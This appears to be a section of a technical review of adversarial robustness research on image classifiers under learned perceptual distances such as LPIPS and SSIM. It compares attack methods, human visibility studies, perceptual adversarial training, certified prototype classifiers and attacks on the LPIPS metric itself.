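### How often the attacks miss

In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested how well the attacks solve the problem they were designed for. They compared the attacks with PWCF, their adaptation of a general-purpose solver for constrained problems, which checks whether a solution satisfies the constraints and whether further searching is likely to help. They attacked another PAT-trained classifier on all 5,000 ImageNet-100 validation images with ε = 0.5. The table gives the results for the margin loss. An attack counts as successful only if the image fooled the classifier and stayed within the bound.

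| Method | Images outside the bound | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-LPA | 41.6% | 56.8% |
| PPGD | 0% | 38.5% |
| LPA | 0% | 97.0% |
| PWCF | 0% | 100% |

PWCF's result shows that a successful attack existed for every image, but PPGD found one for fewer than 40% of them. Testing with PPGD alone would have made this classifier look far more robust than it was. LPA came close to the best possible result. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, all four methods did worse, and 73.8% of Fast-LPA's images exceeded the distance bound.

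PWCF is slow, however. On pixel norms it took about ten times as long as a leading version of PGD, and Liang and colleagues suggest using it for evaluation rather than training. A common compromise is to combine faster attacks. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a benchmark of robustness to many kinds of attack, counts a classifier as correct on an image only if it withstands both PPGD and LPA, with distance measured using AlexNet. PPGD and LPA also work with other metrics, and *R-LPIPS* (2023) runs both with a version of LPIPS trained to resist attack.

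Liang and colleagues also searched for the smallest LPIPS distance at which the classifier's prediction changes. It was much smaller than 0.5 for all 85 images they tried, and they conclude that 0.5 is too large to be a reasonable bound. The result does show that 0.5 is a severe test for this classifier, and that a score near zero at that bound is little help in comparing classifiers. But an undefended classifier fails at tiny distances under any metric, so its failure well within 0.5 doesn't by itself show that the bound is too large. Whether 0.5 is reasonable depends on whether people can see the changes it permits.

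### Attacks limited by SSIM

SSIM is also hard to use as a constraint, because the product of its brightness and structure terms is not convex, but researchers can split its short formula into those terms. Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, set a separate minimum for each term, because each minimum alone gives a convex set within a suitable region. Like LPA, their attack adds penalties to the loss, but it adjusts the penalty weights at every step instead of trying five values in turn.

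One of the paper's examples shows why the choice of limit matters. Two attacks changed the same handwritten 3 by almost identical amounts in L1, L2 and L∞, but one version was nearly unrecognisable (SSIM 0.39), while the other, made by the paper's own attack, was still easy to read (SSIM 0.58).

They then attacked an MNIST network trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.3. PGD succeeded on 7% of images at that bound, while the SSIM attacks succeeded on more than 80% even when the altered image needed an SSIM of at least 0.8. On CIFAR-10, the SSIM attacks fooled three defended networks every time when no minimum SSIM applied. These altered photographs usually remained recognisable, but the changes were sometimes visible even at an SSIM above 0.95, so a minimum SSIM is better at keeping an image recognisable than at hiding the attack.

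Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya (2021), in *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?*, simplified the problem further by holding the average brightness fixed. The remaining SSIM condition confines the altered image to a ball, and approximating the loss as linear makes the problem convex. Their attack solves this problem, recalculates the gradient and solves it again. LPIPS can't be simplified this way because its formula contains an entire network.

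### Demiguise

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Demiguise Attack*, use LPIPS without any fixed bound. Their attack minimises:

λ · D(x, x̃) + f(x̃)

In this formula, D is the squared form of LPIPS, computed with VGG, and f is a loss that falls to zero once the classifier gives the wrong answer. Demiguise penalizes any distance, whereas LPA adds no penalty until an image crosses the bound. Demiguise's penalty encourages small changes but does not cap the final distance, which varies from image to image. The results therefore do not give a robust accuracy at any particular ε.

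Demiguise can be added to existing attacks as an extra penalty. Wang and colleagues combined it with MI-FGSM, a gradient attack, and tested the resulting images on networks other than the one attacked. The share of images that fooled these networks rose by an average of 10% to 30%. They also combined it with HopSkipJump, which needs only a classifier's predictions, not its gradients. The combined attack raised the success rate against Inception-v3 from 69.1% to 99.1%, but the rate hardly changed for the other three networks.

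The changes to pixel values are large and often resemble a shift in lighting or contrast. This may be partly because LPIPS normalises activations, which discards their overall strength. Wang and colleagues describe the changes as invisible and show example images, but they did not test this on people.

An attack can also use pixel and perceptual limits together. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes DAASH, a system that combines several pixel-norm attacks. DAASH uses measures such as SSIM and LPIPS to make the result less noticeable while keeping it within the pixel bound.

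## Does the learned distance match what people see in attacked images?

LPIPS matches what people notice fairly well across whole groups of attacked images, but it is less dependable when an attack optimises against LPIPS itself. Most of the evidence comes from one experiment, in which Laidlaw and colleagues asked online workers whether they could tell attacked photographs from the originals.

### The crowd study

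Laidlaw and colleagues altered ImageNet-100 photographs with seven attacks: L∞, L2, JPEG, StAdv, ReColorAdv, and their own PPGD and LPA, both of which used AlexNet to compute the distance. They ran each attack at a small, a medium and a large bound, for a total of 21 conditions. They used each attack against a classifier trained to resist it, and for PPGD and LPA that classifier was trained with PAT.

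Participants took the same-or-different test that Zhang and colleagues had used on BAPPS, seeing each image of a pair for one second. They called 4.1% of the identical pairs different, so a rate near 4% means that people noticed almost nothing.

The paper reports about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, or roughly five answers per pair, with about 133 pairs per condition. Laidlaw and colleagues' conference slides give a total of 21,000 answers, which fits better with the paper's figure of about 1,000 answers per condition.

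The table shows how often participants answered "different", with the bound in brackets. The L∞ and L2 bounds are on the 0–255 pixel scale.

| Attack | Small bound | Medium bound | Large bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 7% (2) | 11% (4) | 39% (8) |
| L2 | 8% (600) | 12% (1,200) | 51% (2,400) |
| JPEG | 6% (0.0625) | 16% (0.125) | 51% (0.25) |
| StAdv | 8% (0.025) | 17% (0.05) | 37% (0.1) |
| ReColorAdv | 14% (0.03) | 42% (0.06) | 75% (0.12) |
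| PPGD | 7% (0.25) | 9% (0.5) | 25% (1) |
| LPA | 14% (0.25) | 27% (0.5) | 45% (1) |

Laidlaw and colleagues describe bounds with the same label as similarly visible, but the match is loose. At the medium bounds, which they also used to test classifiers on ImageNet-100, participants noticed the changes between 9% and 42% of the time, depending on the attack. Participants noticed recolouring almost four times as often as L∞ noise.

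These rates depend on the viewing conditions. People would probably notice more if they could switch between the two images, and less if they never saw the original. The rates are also averages, so 27% could mean that nearly everyone noticed the same quarter of the images, or that about a quarter of the people noticed any given image. The difference matters to a defender because in the first case most of the attacked images are invisible.

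### What a correlation of 0.94 supports

For each attack, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of "different" answers. The correlation was 0.94 when they used AlexNet to compute the distance and slightly lower with an ordinary ResNet-50. Even an untrained network did better than L2, which had a correlation of 0.88 according to the slides. They conclude that the neural perceptual threat model closely approximates the true perceptual one.

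That conclusion rests on only 21 averages. Raising an attack's bound makes its images both more distant and more visible, so any distance that grows with the size of the change will correlate well with visibility. L2's correlation of 0.88 gives an idea of how much of the agreement comes from this effect. If the 21 conditions were independent, the usual 95% interval would run from about 0.86 to 0.98 for LPIPS and from about 0.72 to 0.95 for L2. But each attack supplies three of the conditions, so they aren't independent and the real uncertainty is probably larger. The study is good evidence that LPIPS follows visibility across these attacks, but much weaker evidence that it does so a lot better than L2.

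A more basic problem is that a threat model has to include or exclude each image individually, and a correlation between averages can hide errors on individual images. A *missed difference* is a pair that people see as different but that gets a small distance, and a *false difference* is a pair that people cannot tell apart but that gets a large one. Suppose an attack's images have an average distance of 0.5 and people notice the change in a fifth of them. The average is the same whether the noticeable images have the largest distances or the smallest. A tighter bound would remove the noticeable images in the first case, but in the second it would keep them and remove images whose changes people can't see.

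The code repository *perceptual-advex* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2021) offers the study's data for download, so anyone can look into this. But each pair has only about five answers, so the visibility of the attack in a single image can be measured only in steps of about 20 percentage points.

The crowd study's results also apply only to ImageNet-100 photographs, so they do not show how visible a distance of 0.5 is on CIFAR-10. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same bound there, but CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and the commands in *perceptual-advex* compute the distance with a version of AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10.

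There is also evidence that LPIPS does not put different kinds of attack on one scale. In *Can perceptual similarity metrics be used to compare adversarial attacks?*, Bezirganyan (2023) tried to use it to compare attacks limited by pixel norms with attacks limited by Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness must move, and how far, to turn one image into another. The paper concluded that LPIPS cannot be used for this comparison.

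### Equal bounds, unequal visibility

PPGD and LPA provide the study's most direct test because both work within the same LPIPS bound. If LPIPS measured visibility, their changes should be about equally hard to spot. At a bound of 0.5, participants called 9% of the PPGD pairs and 27% of the LPA pairs different. Allowing for false alarms widens the gap. If people wrongly answered "different" on 4.1% of the pairs in which they noticed nothing, they noticed about 5% of the PPGD changes and 24% of the LPA changes.

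The other bounds show the same pattern, with 7% for PPGD and 14% for LPA at 0.25, and 25% for PPGD and 45% for LPA at 1. LPA at a bound of 0.5 was about as visible as PPGD at a bound of 1, so switching to the stronger attack increased visibility about as much as doubling the bound.

The 18-point gap at 0.5 is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is nearly four times its standard error even when all the answers about each pair are counted as a single answer. A difference in targets is also unlikely to explain it, because both attacks were aimed at PAT-trained classifiers.

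The more serious alternative explanation is that PPGD's images tended to stop well short of the 0.5 bound while LPA's came close to it. PPGD's changes would then be less visible even under a perfect metric. The published table lists the bounds rather than the distances the images reached, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

In the table, PPGD at a bound of 1 was slightly less visible than LPA at 0.5. If average distance alone determined visibility, PPGD's images would have to lie at an average distance of 0.5 or less, leaving at least half of the allowance unused. The same reasoning applies one step down, where PPGD at 0.5 (9%) was less visible than LPA at 0.25 (14%). PPGD may well leave some of its allowance unused, but half is a lot for an attack that keeps stepping outwards and pulls an image back only when it crosses the bound. Measuring the distances in the released images would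 show how much it leaves unused.

The remaining difference between the two attacks is how well they search. At a bound of 0.5, LPA fooled the PAT-trained classifier on 98.4% of images, while PPGD fooled it on 68.6%. A change that people can see but that barely affects AlexNet's activations is useful to an attacker because it uses up little of the allowed distance. It may also do more to a classifier that has already learned to resist subtler changes. Neither attack looks for visible changes, but the one that searches better is likely to find more changes of this kind.

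LPA's advantage does not come only from being easier to see. At roughly equal visibility, it still fooled the classifier more often than PPGD did:

| Attack and bound | Answered "different" | Fooled the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| PPGD, 1 | 25% | 91.8% |
| LPA, 0.5 | 27% | 98.4% |

The comparison with pixel norms also favours the perceptual attacks. People noticed a difference about as often with LPA at its small bound as with L2 at its medium bound (14% and 12% of pairs), but LPA succeeded on 76.5% of images and L2 on 59.0%, although the two were tested on different classifiers. Laidlaw and colleagues' claim that their attacks are the strongest for their visibility is therefore better supported than their claim that the attacks are imperceptible. They describe LPA as cutting a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet-100 to 2.4% "while remaining imperceptible", but people noticed a difference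 in 27% of pairs at the bound used in that test (0.5).

The study sets no cutoff for imperceptibility, so whether 27% is acceptable depends on the definition. If a change counts as imperceptible when people notice it less than half the time, LPA passes even at a bound of 1. If people must call the altered pairs different no more often than identical ones, PPGD narrowly fails even at a bound of 0.5.

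A threat model permits every image inside the bound, including images that neither attack found. The 27% rate is therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum for how visible the changes in permitted images can be. An attack aimed at LPIPS can search for more visible changes.

### LPIPS as a measurement

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 limit the attack with a pixel norm and, if they use LPIPS at all, report it afterwards. There are too few of them to show how common this practice is, but it makes sense because an attack that never optimises against LPIPS isn't pushed towards the metric's errors. A low LPIPS distance from such an attack is therefore better evidence that people would see little difference than the same distance from PPGD or LPA.

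Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, study transfer attacks, which an attacker builds on one network and uses against others. Their standard limit is an L∞ distance of 16/255. They report nine measures of image quality, including LPIPS, because they consider no single metric perfect. At a fixed limit, the attacks that fool more networks also tend to look worse, because they push many pixel values to the limit. This resembles the gap between PPGD and LPA, but here the limit is a pixel norm and the evidence comes from metrics instead of people.

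They therefore compare attacks at the same success rate rather than at the same limit. Compared this way, the stronger attacks score better on almost every quality measure. They also add a penalty on the largest pixel change, which lowers LPIPS by 17% on average at 16/255 without reducing the success rate.

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* limits the total of all pixel changes (the L1 norm) and adds a cap on each change. For one attack on an ImageNet classifier, a cap of 4/255 preserved about 95% of the original success rate while reducing median LPIPS by 68% and median DISTS by 62%. The paper presents this as evidence of lower measured distortion, "not human imperceptibility".

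Some work relies on the pixel norm alone to keep changes small. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) built a set of 216,000 attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, using L∞ limits of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. Participants in the crowd study noticed 39% of L∞ changes at 8/255, the lowest of these limits. That figure may not apply exactly to RAID, because the crowd study's attacks targeted a classifier trained to resist them and may have needed more conspicuous patterns. The result is still a reason not to assume that such limits keep an attack hidden.

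A bare LPIPS value means little to most readers, so it helps to measure some familiar changes on the same scale. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, did this for an attack on models that answer questions about pictures. The attack leaves the answer unchanged but distorts the model's confidence in it, within an L∞ limit of 8/255. The average results were as follows (a lower LPIPS or a higher SSIM means more similar images):

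| Change to the image | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Saving again as a high-quality JPEG | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| The attack | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Cropping by two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The attack's LPIPS distance from the original is about eleven times that of the JPEG re-encoding and slightly less than that of the crop. The attack may still be easier to see than the crop, because LPIPS compares images position by position. Part of the crop's distance may therefore come from a slight misalignment that few people would notice, while the attack's distance comes from added noise. SSIM, which is even more sensitive to misalignment, puts the crop much further from the original than the attack. Because the gap between the crop and the attack depends so much on the metric, the comparison gives only a rough sense of scale.

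LPIPS values also varied widely between images. The highest for a single attacked image was 0.385, nearly six times the mean of 0.067. Khanmohammadi and colleagues report that a minority of the changes are perceptible on close inspection, and they do not claim that the changes are invisible. The mean cannot be compared directly with Laidlaw and colleagues' bound of 0.5, because different versions of LPIPS use different scales.

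## Does training within a learned distance protect against unforeseen attacks?

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) protects a classifier against some attacks it was not trained on, and more than training against a pixel norm does. The amount of protection depends heavily on the size of the training bound, and strong attacks within an LPIPS bound still succeed. Later defences have done much better against those attacks, but only slightly better against several different kinds of attack at once.

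### The training objective

Laidlaw and colleagues took the min-max problem of ordinary adversarial training and put the learned distance in place of the pixel norm:

min over θ of E [ max over x̃ with ‖φ(x̃) − φ(x)‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x̃), y) ]

As before, θ stands for the classifier's weights. L is now the cross-entropy loss, and Fast-LPA carries out the inner search.

In externally bounded PAT, a separate AlexNet with fixed weights supplies φ, so the permitted versions of each image stay the same throughout training. In self-bounded PAT, φ comes from the classifier being trained, so the distance changes whenever the weights do, and an altered image inside the bound early in training may lie outside it later. In the crowd study, even an untrained network's distances matched human answers better than L2 did, so the distance may still be usable at the start, when the weights are random. The classifier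 could also lower its training loss by making its activations more sensitive, which would shrink the permitted set without improving its recognition of images. Laidlaw and colleagues do not test for this, though self-bounded PAT did produce fairly robust classifiers.

PAT attacks only those training images that the classifier already labels correctly. This saves time and preserves clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered images. It also costs some robustness. When Laidlaw and colleagues attacked every image instead, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.4% to 74.5%, but union accuracy rose from 21.9% to 26.8%. (Union accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every attack in a set.)

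### Results on two datasets

On ImageNet-100, Laidlaw and colleagues tested ResNet-50 classifiers against five attacks, at the medium bounds from their crowd study. They used AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, for L∞ and L2. PAT used none of the five attacks in training.

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
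| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| One of the five, chosen at random each step | 78.6% | 38.3% | 26.4% | 61.3% | 1.4% | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |
| PAT, bounded by AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% |

Self-bounded PAT was slightly worse than L2 training against L∞, L2 and JPEG attacks. Its advantage came entirely from warping and recolouring attacks, where its accuracy was about 28 and 14 points higher, respectively. Those two attacks strongly affect union accuracy, which cannot exceed accuracy under the most damaging attack.

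On CIFAR-10, the set had four attacks, without JPEG, and the competing defences were stronger. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one classifier on all four attacks at once, using whichever produced the highest loss. They did not try this on ImageNet-100 because it multiplies the training time by the number of attacks. They also tested manifold regularisation, a defence that does not train on attacks.

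| Training | Clean | Union of four attacks | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 86.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| All four attacks, highest loss | 84.0% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Manifold regularisation | 72.1% | 21.2% | 9.1% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| PAT, bounded by AlexNet | 71.6% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

The paper's headline claim, that PAT more than doubles the union accuracy of the next best model, holds on ImageNet-100 (32.5% against 12.3%), but that comparison omits the strongest competing model from CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the better version of PAT reached 27.8% union accuracy, against 21.4% for that model, but lost 12 points of clean accuracy. The self-bounded version was ahead by only half a point.

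Even a tie would be a good result for PAT, though, because the competing method trained on all four test attacks, while PAT trained on none of them and took a quarter of the time. A defender who knows which attack to expect should still train against it. Under L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, L∞ training kept 49.0% accuracy, compared with 28.7% for AlexNet-bounded PAT.

### Why the training bound matters so much

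Laidlaw and colleagues explain PAT's broad protection by measuring images from all five attacks. Pixel distances differ enormously between attacks, so a pixel bound wide enough to include them all would be too wide to train with. LPIPS distances are similar across the attacks, so one moderate bound can cover most of them.

If this explanation is right, the protection should fade once the training bound falls well below the size of the test attacks. Those attacks had an average AlexNet distance of 1.13 on CIFAR-10. Laidlaw and colleagues trained AlexNet-bounded classifiers at bounds of 0.7 and 1, and Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, a paper from the NeurIPS 2022 conference, added one at 0.5:

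| Training bound | Clean | StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.6% | 5.8% | 2.1% |
| 0.7 | 80.0% | 33.2% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 71.6% | 64.5% | 27.8% |

With a bound of 0.5, PAT has a lower union accuracy than plain L2 training. The self-bounded version is just as sensitive to the bound. Fast-LPA lets some training images exceed the bound, and when Laidlaw and colleagues forced all of them to stay within it, union accuracy fell from 21.9% to 5.8%. Much of the reported protection therefore came from training images that exceeded the bound.

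Laidlaw and colleagues were surprised that, on CIFAR-10, AlexNet-bounded PAT resisted StAdv better than training on StAdv did (64.5% accuracy versus 53.9%). The size of the bound explains this result too, since doubling the bound in the StAdv training raised its accuracy to 76.1%.

So PAT protects mainly against attacks that are roughly covered by the set of perturbations it trains on. Dai and colleagues reserve the word "unforeseen" for attacks from a strictly larger set than the one used in training, and they point out that the LPIPS set already contains a large part of the other attacks. This is a fair objection to the word, but it barely reduces the practical benefit that the defender does not have to list the attacks in advance.

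A classifier can still fail against attacks within the distance it trained on. With an AlexNet bound of 0.5, LPA cut the best classifier's accuracy to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. The CIFAR-10 classifier had trained with an AlexNet bound of 1, twice the test bound. It probably failed because its training attacks were weak. Fast-LPA, which generated them, takes 10 steps per image in a single run, while LPA takes 40 steps in each of five rounds. Visible changes can explain only part of the failure, since people in the crowd study noticed a difference in just 27% of LPA pairs at this bound.

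### A faster version and ordinary image damage

PAT took about five days on four graphics processors for ImageNet-100. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021), found a much cheaper approximation. Suppose that LPIPS used only one layer of the classifier. The classifier can then be written as f(x) = h(φ(x)), where φ produces that layer's activations and h does the rest. If u is the change in the activations, the attack solves:

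max over u of L(h(φ(x) + u), y), subject to ‖u‖ ≤ ε and φ(x) + u = φ(x̃) for some image x̃

The last condition is the difficult one, because it requires the search to find an actual image. Kireev and colleagues drop it. That leaves an ordinary Euclidean ball, so training only has to add a small vector to the activations as the image passes through the network. With several layers, each layer gets its own vector and bound. A single gradient step is enough to choose the vectors.

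The relaxed problem includes activations that no image could produce, so some of the training effort goes into impossible cases. But training is faster than with PAT, taking 1.8 hours on CIFAR-10 compared with 9.4 hours for PAT with the same network. Training against a pixel norm took 1.3 hours.

Kireev and colleagues wanted to protect classifiers against common corruptions, such as blur, noise, fog and compression, which are not optimised to fool them. They averaged accuracy over 15 corruptions at five severity levels. AugMix, in the table below, trains on random mixtures of edited images.

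| Training | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 47.5% |
| PAT | 82.4% | 45.2% |
| L2 adversarial training | 83.4% | 48.4% |
| Relaxed LPIPS training | 84.1% | 48.8% |
| AugMix | 86.9% | 52.3% |
| AugMix with relaxed LPIPS training | 88.5% | 54.8% |

The learned distance improved on L2 training by less than a point. AugMix helped more, and combining the two worked better than either alone.

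PAT's 45.2% accuracy on ImageNet-100 is lower than that of ordinary training, yet Laidlaw and colleagues report that PAT improves robustness to the same corruptions. The two groups measure robustness differently. Laidlaw and colleagues count only the errors that corruption adds to a classifier's clean error, which favours a classifier that makes more errors on clean images. Kireev and colleagues report plain accuracy, and the PAT classifier scored 71.5% on clean images, compared with 86.6% for the ordinary one.

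The comparison is also a little unfair to PAT. Kireev and colleagues tuned the bounds of the other adversarial methods for corruptions but lacked the resources to do so for PAT on ImageNet-100, so they used classifiers that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained to resist attacks. The bound makes a big difference. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, L∞ training scored 82.7% with a bound of 1/255 but only 73.8% with the customary 8/255, slightly worse than ordinary training. Since the best bound for corruptions is so much smaller than the customary one, success on corruptions is poor evidence of robustness to attacks.

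### Penalising variation

Dai and colleagues ask when robustness to one set of changes, S, carries over to a larger set, T. Their answer depends on how far the classifier's features move. Let h be the part of the network that computes the features. Its variation over T is the largest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of an image, averaged over images:

V(h, T) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ]

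Dai and colleagues prove that the expected worst-case loss over T exceeds that over S by at most a constant times V(h, T), so the loss can't rise much if the features vary little across T. The constant reflects how sharply the loss responds to changes in the features.

A defender who does not know T cannot measure V(h, T), but can measure V(h, S) during training and hope that keeping it low also keeps V(h, T) low. For linear features and pixel norms, Dai and colleagues prove that V(h, T) is at most a fixed multiple of V(h, S). For neural networks they have only measurements, and they acknowledge that their bounds can be loose.

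The resulting method, variation regularisation, adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · max over x′, x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖

In PAT-VR, S is the set permitted by an LPIPS bound. Dai and colleagues used AlexNet for the distance and tested on CIFAR-10, with the same four attacks in the union:

| Training bound | Penalty weight λ | Clean | Union | PPGD | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (plain PAT) | 86.6% | 2.1% | 16.2% | 2.2% |
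| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.1% | 24.9% | 48.7% | 29.7% |
| 1 | 0 (plain PAT) | 71.6% | 27.8% | 26.6% | 9.8% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 72.5% | 28.8% | 56.9% | 30.8% |

The model in the second row may be more useful in practice than the one in the last row, which the paper calls the state of the art. Its union accuracy is nearly that of plain PAT at a bound of 1, and it labels 85.1% of clean images correctly instead of 71.6%. The penalty seems to provide much of the robustness that otherwise requires a wide bound, while reducing clean accuracy far less.

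Laidlaw and colleagues recommended accuracy under LPA as a proxy for robustness to many kinds of attack, because their best classifiers under LPA also had the best union accuracy. In PAT-VR, however, the penalty tripled accuracy under LPA at a bound of 1 but raised union accuracy by only one point.

### Wider tests

Four or five familiar attacks cover little of what an attacker might try. Kang and colleagues built the benchmark ImageNet-UA from attacks that defenders are not supposed to use in training. A 2023 revision of their paper, with Maximilian Kaufmann as first author, has eight core attacks: JPEG, elastic warping, snowflakes, pixelation, wood-grain rings, striped noise, coloured polygons, and bars with shifted colours. The attacker uses gradients to optimise details such as the brightness of each snowflake. The benchmark's score is the average accuracy over the eight attacks.

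Most of these changes are easy to see, so they fall outside the perceptual threat model. The researchers ran a human study to check that the changed images keep their meaning. There is no particular reason to expect a classifier trained on subtle changes to withstand obvious ones. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 1.6%, one trained against L∞ scored 10.0%, and one trained against L2 scored 13.9%. DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled images without adversarial training, scored 27.7%. Scale and varied training data can therefore help against unforeseen attacks too, at least on average.

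Averaging obscures some near-total failures. The L2-trained ResNet-50 kept 39.7% accuracy against the JPEG attack but 0.3% against the polygon attack, so its union accuracy over the eight attacks is at most 0.3%.

Union accuracy was still very low in 2025. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports results on twelve attacks, eight from ImageNet-UA and four from the CIFAR-10 tests of PAT. For a classifier trained on StAdv, stronger regularisation raised average accuracy from 45.3% to 51.8% and union accuracy from 1.0% to 5.2%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The main obstacle was L∞ noise, where accuracy rose from 1.5% to only 9.4%. This classifier was trained on warps instead of a learned distance, so the figures do not test PAT directly, but they show how much harder it is to withstand twelve attacks than four.

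### Certificates from prototypes

Accuracy under attack gives only an upper bound on robustness. Certificates give a lower bound by proving that no change within the allowed distance can alter the classifier's answer. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) produced what they believe are the first certificates for LPIPS distance.

The classifier stores a set of labelled points, called prototypes, in the space of AlexNet's normalised activations. To classify an image x, it computes the image's normalised activations φ(x) and outputs the label of the nearest prototype. Training moves the prototypes but doesn't change AlexNet. Since LPIPS is the Euclidean distance in this space, any proof about distances there also applies to LPIPS.

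The simplest certificate needs only the triangle inequality. Suppose that an image lies 1.4 from the nearest prototype of its correct class and 2.6 from the nearest prototype of any other class. If an attacker moves the image by a distance r, the correct prototype is at most 1.4 + r away, and every wrong one is at least 2.6 − r away. The answer can change only if these two distances meet:

1.4 + r ≥ 2.6 − r, and therefore r ≥ 0.6

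The certified radius is half the gap between the image's distance to the correct prototype and its distance to the nearest wrong one. After any attack within a bound of 0.5, the correct prototype is at most 1.9 away and the wrong ones are at least 2.1 away, so the attack cannot succeed. If the nearest wrong prototype were 2.2 away before the attack, the certified radius would be 0.4. The image might still be safe at 0.5, but this argument would not prove it.

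Voráček and Hein improve on this by using geometry. The points equally far from two prototypes form a flat boundary, and a formula gives the distance to it:

(2.6² − 1.4²) / (2D)

Here D is the distance between the two prototypes. If D is 3, the certified radius for that pair rises from 0.6 to 0.8. It can rise further because most points in the space do not correspond to any image. LPIPS scales the activations at each position to a fixed length, and AlexNet's activations are never negative, so the proof need only cover points with both properties.

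On CIFAR-10 the classifier had a clean accuracy of 80.3% and a certified accuracy of 40.5%. LPA left it with 70.3%, so its true robust accuracy lies somewhere between 40.5% and 70.3%. Voráček and Hein compare this with AlexNet-bounded PAT, which had a clean accuracy of 71.6% and at most 9.8% under LPA. (The comparison assumes that both papers used the same version of AlexNet.)

This robustness did not extend to attacks bounded by pixel norms. Under L∞ attacks, accuracy was 49% at a bound of 1/255, 2% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255. AlexNet-bounded PAT kept 28.7% accuracy at 8/255. Voráček and Hein therefore consider it an open question whether robustness in LPIPS leads to robustness against other attacks.

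They report that the classifier is provably safe on 40.5% of images within the certified LPIPS distance, but that it classified only 2% correctly under L∞ changes of 4/255. If both figures are for the same test images, a change of 4/255 or less must have moved at least 38% of them beyond the certified distance. In the crowd study, which used larger photographs, people noticed only 11% of L∞ changes of that size. Many of the changes that exceeded the certified distance are therefore probably false differences, meaning that LPIPS assigns them a large distance even though few people would see them.

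*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) still cites the 40.5% and 9.8% figures, and explains that a prototype certificate holds only in the space that contains the prototypes. Turning it into a guarantee about pixels requires a limit on how much the network can stretch a small change. If a pixel change of size r never moves the features by more than L · r, a certified radius of ε in feature space guarantees a radius of ε/L in pixel space. With L = 10, the 0.6 in the example would shrink to 0.06. An ordinary network has no built-in limit small enough to be useful.

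Khan and colleagues therefore train the network to amplify changes to the image less, by adding random noise to the training images and penalising the network when its features move too far. On MNIST, their prototype classifier kept about 53% accuracy under PGD with a bound of 0.2, while the accuracy of classifiers without this training collapsed. But random samples cannot rule out a rare direction in which the network amplifies a change much more, so the measured accuracy does not guarantee robustness.

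## Can the similarity metric itself be fooled?

An attacker can fool a learned similarity metric with the same gradient methods that fool classifiers, because the metric gets its distances from a neural network's activations. Kettunen and colleagues attacked LPIPS in 2019, a year before Laidlaw and colleagues built a threat model on it. They started from two conditions that a distance must meet to match human perception:

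1. The distance is large when people see a large difference between two images.
2. The distance is small when people see the two images as similar.

Breaking the first condition produces missed differences, which let visibly altered images into the threat model's permitted set. Breaking the second produces false differences, which exclude alterations that nobody would notice.

### Two attacks on LPIPS

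The first attack searches for missed differences. It takes a photograph a and a different picture b, and looks for the image x that comes closest to b in L2 while staying within a small LPIPS distance of a:

min over x of ‖x − b‖², subject to d(a, x) ≤ ε

Kettunen and colleagues set ε to the LPIPS distance between the photograph and a slightly noisy copy of it. If LPIPS met the first condition, every image within that distance would look about as similar to the photograph as the noisy copy does. They ran the attack on 30 photographs. On average, the final image was 16.2 times as far from the original in L2 as the noisy copy was with the VGG version of LPIPS, and 15.2 times as far with the SqueezeNet version. Shifting an image slightly also produces a large L2 distance, so the distance alone doesn't prove that two images look different. But the attack had moved the image towards a different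 picture, and the published examples look nothing like the originals.

The second attack searches for false differences. It makes the LPIPS distance as large as possible while keeping the L2 change small:

max over x of d(a, x), subject to ‖a − x‖² ≤ ε

Kettunen and colleagues used the average LPIPS distance between different photographs in their dataset as a baseline. The distance between a photograph and the near-copy produced by the attack was 3.12 times that average with VGG and 1.74 times with SqueezeNet.

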